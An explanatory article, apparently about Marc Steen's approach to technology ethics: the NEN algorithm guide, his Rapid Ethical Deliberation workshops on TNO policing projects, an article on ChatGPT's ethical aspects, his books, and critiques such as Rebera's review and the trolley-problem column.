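Veenman gives an example of how a neutral-looking rule can discriminate. An algorithm that treats frequent cash payments as a sign of money laundering will pick out more people from cultures where paying cash is normal. The guide's minimum requirements therefore include demographic parity. If 10% of the population has a migration background, about 10% of the people selected should too, and an organisation has to justify a large deviation or change its approach.

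This requirement improves on "98% accurate" because an official can check it and it would expose some of the bias that the extended matrix places among the false positives. It does not cover the rest of the matrix. In the invented example, the system would meet the requirement if 296 of the 2,960 people it flagged had a migration background, even though two thirds of the 2,960 would still be innocent. The requirement also would not help the claimant with the groceries unless the organisation took the checklist's questions about purpose seriously, but Veenman says the guide "does not act as a referee".

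## Teaching ethics to people who build technology

The NEN guide is a checklist, a format Steen deliberately avoids in his own method. A team that has ticked every box may conclude that its work is approved and stop thinking about ethics, which is the rubber stamp he complained about to Byford. He would rather have teams use ethics to steer, by continually asking where the technology is going and whom it affects, and changing the design when they dislike the answer.

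The argument for steering is partly about timing. *A Method for Rapid Ethical Deliberation in Research and Innovation Projects* (Steen, Neef and Schaap, 2021) refers to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a team can change almost anything at the start of a project but knows little about the effects, and by the end knows much more but can change very little. A single approval at either end is therefore badly timed.

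Steen divides the work into three steps, which Byford and Steen discussed in the podcast:

1. The team identifies a handful of issues that are or may be at stake. If it finds too many it groups them, and if it finds too few it keeps looking.
2. It discusses these issues with people inside and outside the organisation.
3. It makes a decision, for example between two design options, and tests that decision in an experiment.

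Then the team starts again, because some problems only become visible once there is a working version. With the fines agency's reminder calls, for example, a team might identify the risk that people with serious debts never get a call, discuss it with debt counsellors, and then try calling some of the people the algorithm had passed over. The second step, discussing the risk with outsiders, is the hardest to arrange, because it takes time and they may object to the whole project.

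### Ninety minutes per project

Steen designed Rapid Ethical Deliberation with Martijn Neef and Tamar Schaap, two colleagues at TNO, to get busy researchers to start thinking about ethics. They had noticed that many people at TNO expected ethics to be vague, slow and bad for creativity. Existing methods did little to change this view. Value-sensitive design involves three stages of study, and Ethical Impact Assessment has six stages with pages of questions for each. The new method borrows from both but sacrifices some depth for speed.

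The method consists of two meetings, ideally attended by the same people. First, one or two members of the project team spend about half an hour explaining the project to one or two facilitators. Several days later they hold a workshop of about an hour. The team members state the problem they want to solve in a sentence or two and describe one solution in practical terms. They name possible ethical issues, using a list of values if necessary, and discuss these from each of Steen's four perspectives. At the end they write down what they have learned, what they still need to find out and what they will do next. The facilitators guide the process, and the team is responsible for the content and the follow-up. A larger group can split into four subgroups, which each take one perspective and then compare notes.

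Steen and colleagues tried the method on four TNO projects about policing and public safety:

| Project | What came up | What the team planned |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests by "pedo-hunters", citizens who trace suspects online, arrange to meet them and detain them | Citizens can call the police only when the suspect arrives, and the meeting may turn violent before officers get there | Discuss a better handover with the police |
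| A system that finds background information while officers are on their way to an emergency | Operators may follow its output without thinking, and they have to be both quick and thorough | Look for ways to make the system encourage critical thinking |
| Automatic monitoring of neighbourhood watch groups on WhatsApp | It was unclear which police task this belonged to, and whether such a group is a private or a public space | Ask the police where it would fit |
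| A tool for assessing the risk that young people will slide into organised crime | Some partners might use it to support vulnerable people, others to arrest potential offenders | Discuss the purpose with the partners |

The last two results are the most impressive, because each workshop exposed a basic question that the project had left open. If the partners never agree on what the crime tool is for, the same information about a teenager could lead to a visit from a youth worker or from a police officer. The older tool that the team wanted to adapt already had one good safeguard. It shows which warning signs are present and which are missing, without giving a score, so professionals have to interpret them.

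Only TNO staff took part. No citizens or police officers attended, whereas officers had at least been present in FRUX. Their absence matters most in the case of the pedo-hunters. The team discussed the citizens' sense of duty, the duties of the police and the courage that both need, but the published account does not mention discussing a person whom the hunters have wrongly accused. A defence lawyer might have asked whether police help would lead to more hunts. The authors recognise that the method needs outsiders, but they left this for later because it would raise new questions about power and participation.

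The trial also cannot show that the four perspectives produced the ideas. The authors chose projects they expected to benefit, ran the sessions themselves and looked for what they called "aha" moments, when participants saw their project in a new way. They found some in every workshop. Duties and virtues each led to such moments in three projects, and consequences and relationships each did in two. But the authors did not compare the workshops with an hour of ordinary discussion, which might have raised the same questions, or study whether the projects turned out better.

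They put "rapid" in the method's name to appeal to people who are used to rapid prototyping, but acknowledge that the word is a little ironic because deliberation takes time. They present the method as a first step and warn that stopping after one session could lead to "ethics washing", in which an organisation uses ethics to look good without changing anything.

### ChatGPT and the seven requirements

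Steen worked through a longer example with Joachim de Greeff, Maaike de Boer and Cor Veenman in "Ethical aspects of ChatGPT", published online in September 2024 and in the 2025 volume of AI and Ethics. The article covers only the first of the three steps. Steen and his co-authors identified issues from the literature and their own experience, but did not discuss them with outsiders or make design decisions.

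They started with the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that the European Commission's expert group had derived from its four principles. They looked at each requirement from the four ethical perspectives and added technical analysis where a question required measurement. They also considered three levels: the individual who uses a chatbot, the organisation that deploys it, and society. They included the organisational level because that is where an organisation can change something, and noted that a 2023 framework by Laura Weidinger and colleagues does not treat it as a separate level.

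This grid has 28 combinations of requirement and perspective, and the authors marked 23 of them as useful for ChatGPT. They also marked technical analysis as useful for robustness, transparency, fairness and well-being. The last column shows the five combinations that they left blank:

| Requirement | What it asks for | Perspectives left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People keep control of the system and of their own choices | Relationships |
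| Technical robustness and safety | The system works reliably and withstands attacks | Relationships, virtues |
| Privacy and data governance | The organisation protects personal data and checks its quality | None |
| Transparency | People can find out how the system works and know that it is a machine | Consequences |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system is open to everyone and does not disadvantage particular groups | None |
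| Societal and environmental well-being | The system does no harm to society or nature | None |
| Accountability | Auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress | Consequences |

On fairness, all four perspectives had something to contribute.

**Consequences.** The harms fall on people who suffer discrimination, while the companies that develop and deploy ChatGPT get most of the benefits. Access is also unequal, and the authors asked who would be able to use later, more powerful versions.

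**Duties and rights.** Users have a right to fair treatment, so companies have a duty to compile and document their training data carefully. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination.

**Relationships.** When people use a chatbot to look for information, its owner gains power over them. The authors noted that social media had influenced elections and expected worse from chatbots and social media combined. They also asked who is missing when a company consults the people its system affects.

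Someone who uses ChatGPT's output uncritically may pass on biased or false text and become less fair and less honest. Developers need the virtue of justice, and also the courage to raise the subject in a project meeting that already has a full agenda.

Each perspective raises something that the others miss, and the remark about the meeting clearly comes from long experience of meetings. But the result is a list of concerns. The authors did not measure how biased ChatGPT's answers were, and much of what they wrote about power would apply equally to a search engine. The blanks also mean less than they seem to, since the authors left relationships blank under human agency partly because they had decided to discuss that subject under fairness.

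Nine days after the article appeared, Steen, de Greeff and colleagues (2024) explained in *Author Correction* that some "blockades for the peer review" had remained in the text at the proof stage. These were probably passages they had blacked out to hide their identities from reviewers. The notice mentions no change to the findings.

The article's description of ChatGPT is now out of date. It described a program that returns statistically probable text and has no common sense and little notion of truth, and it quoted a 2022 sentence in which the program recommended eating glass. The article also stated that ChatGPT switches to fixed rules when a prompt contains sensitive words. That was too simple even then, because OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse some requests. The best models of 2026 carry out software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved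 mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

This also affects the advice. The recommendation under human agency was to take a middle course between using ChatGPT slavishly and refusing to use it, by treating it as an assistant, examining its output and choosing what to keep. That works when the output is a draft. But a system that sends the e-mail or changes the software itself may act before anybody has examined anything, so the user also has to decide beforehand what it is allowed to do.

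### Can the four perspectives be combined?

The article acknowledges that the four perspectives rest on different assumptions and may be incompatible. For example, a consequentialist may accept a violation of one person's rights if enough other people benefit, while a duty ethicist may not. A philosopher might object that nobody can consistently believe both theories. The article argues that a project team can still use the perspectives side by side, as someone walks around an object to see it from different angles. People in projects already do this without noticing when they move from a product's benefits to its privacy rules in the same meeting.

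The paper adds the condition that a team must respect each perspective's own logic. The team should not, for example, calculate how much one group's right is worth compared with another's.

This is a good reply for the first step, where the team tries to notice as much as possible and does not need a consistent theory to draw up a list. It is less helpful for the third step, when the team has to choose. The ban on calculating with rights still leaves room for judgement. The team could ask whether a measure is proportionate, as the court did in the SyRI case, but neither the grid nor the workshop includes such a test.

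### The 2022 book

*Ethics for People Who Work in Tech* came out in October 2022 but is dated 2023. Steen wrote it for engineers, designers, software developers and data scientists, and also for managers, marketers, buyers of technology and policy makers. The first part introduces general questions, such as whether technology is neutral and how privacy differs from data protection. The second explains the four perspectives, and the third presents human-centred design, value-sensitive design and responsible innovation as ways to put them into practice.

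Steen's main argument in the book is that ethics is something people do and get better at with practice. Because he thinks people construct morality together, he asks many questions, offers few answers, and addresses readers directly about their own work.

Andrew Rebera, a philosopher at KU Leuven, reviewed the book favourably in *‘Doing’ technology ethics* (2023). He found it accessible without dumbing down and thought the discussion of responsible innovation was one of its most successful parts. He considered its insistence on practice its greatest strength, because a list of current issues in AI ethics would have been static. He concluded that he thinks the book succeeds in supporting people in tech.

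He also noticed that Steen favours relational ethics and virtue ethics, since the chapters on them have no sections on their limitations, while those on consequentialism and duty ethics do. Rebera supplied two objections to virtue ethics that the book omits. One is that character influences behaviour less than virtue ethicists suppose, because people also respond to their mood or to the presence of somebody in authority. Steen's thesis supports this objection, since the scope of FRUX and his dislike of timesheets sometimes outweighed his wish to listen to the police officers.

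The other objection is that virtues are rare and hard to acquire. Steen tells readers who find the word old-fashioned to think of virtues as "superpowers". Rebera wondered whether it is realistic to strive for superpowers, and why half-developed virtues should guide a designer better than thinking about consequences or rights. The ChatGPT article partly answers both objections, since it says that people develop virtues over time and that organisations can make this easier or harder. But this answer puts much of the responsibility on organisations, which many of Steen's readers do not run.

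Rebera's most practical criticism was that many readers may lack the power to follow Steen's advice. Steen tells them they can allocate budgets to this kind of work, but many will reply that they don't control budgets. Contracts and grant applications often fix a project's results before anybody can question them. Steen ties responsibility to both knowledge and agency, meaning the power to act. Someone who finishes his book has gained knowledge but may have no more power than before, and Rebera asked what such a person should do. He conceded that there are no easy answers and credited Steen with not hiding the problem. He would also have liked more on the relation between ethics and law, because many readers will work with people who treat ethics as a matter of compliance.

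The review is one philosopher's judgement of a book for engineers. It is good evidence that the book is clear and fair-minded in most places, but it cannot show whether the book has changed how any of its readers work.

### Columns, talks and the trolley problem

Steen has also presented this material in magazines. TNO lists four articles from 2023 in AG Connect, a Dutch magazine for IT professionals. One applied the four perspectives to ChatGPT the year before the academic article appeared, and another was about systems thinking. He also wrote an article for iBestuur, which covers digital government, about developing an ethical compass. In 2024 he explained his method for reflection and deliberation in Justitiële Verkenningen, a Dutch journal on justice policy. TechTarget, which publishes Computer Weekly, has a contributor page for him.

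His two columns in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main international association for computing, reached a wider readership. The first, "Ethics as a participatory and iterative process" (2023), takes its title from his approach. The second, "The problem with the Trolley Problem and the need for Systems Thinking" (2024), criticizes the best-known thought experiment in ethics. In it, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can divert it to a track where it will kill one. People often apply this to self-driving cars by asking whom the car should hit.

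Steen's alternative, named in the column's title, is systems thinking, by which he means taking the same wide view as in the drawing of the soldiers and their robots, and moving between a technology's details and the whole. If a team is arguing about a button on a screen, he may ask about the business model behind it. If it is discussing fairness in the abstract, he may ask which button would make the product fairer. The trolley problem allows neither move, because it fixes the options in advance and gives one person a few seconds to choose. For a self-driving car, many people make the useful decisions much earlier, when they settle how fast it may drive, where it may operate, and who has to approve it.

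Philosophers who use the puzzle can fairly reply that they leave out the context on purpose. They want to find out whether people see a moral difference between killing and letting die, and a more realistic story would make that harder. Steen's objection is therefore much stronger against engineers who treat the puzzle as a design problem than against philosophers who use it as an experiment.

Besides his podcast conversation with Byford, he discussed the book with Marco Ciappelli in *Ethics for People Who Work in Tech*, an episode of the Redefining Society Podcast. His talks and articles reach people he will never meet in a project. In the workshops and his advisory work for TNO's clients, he can ask his questions about a particular design while the team can still change it.

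### A fellowship in Berlin and a book for citizens

Steen's second book is for people who neither build technology nor commission it. He worked on it as a fellow of the Weizenbaum Institute, which studies digital society. The institute is named after Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and found that people credited it with intelligence and empathy even after he explained how simple it was. The ChatGPT article uses ELIZA as a warning about how easily people attribute these qualities to newer chatbots.

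According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Open Fellowship Program*, the scheme ran from 2023 to summer 2025 and brought 28 researchers to Berlin for up to three months each. Steen's stay therefore fell within that period and lasted at most three months.

The Weizenbaum Institute describes the planned book as an introduction to various technologies for a broad audience. Its message is that people can act as citizens rather than passive consumers, and can use technology to promote freedom, justice, democracy and conviviality (living together well). Rebera's question about knowledge without power will be harder to answer for these readers than for engineers. An engineer without a budget can still speak up in a meeting, but a benefit claimant is not invited to such meetings and may have to go to court or find a politician who will listen.

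The book does not appear to have been published by December 2026, and TNO's selection of Steen's publications includes only the first.
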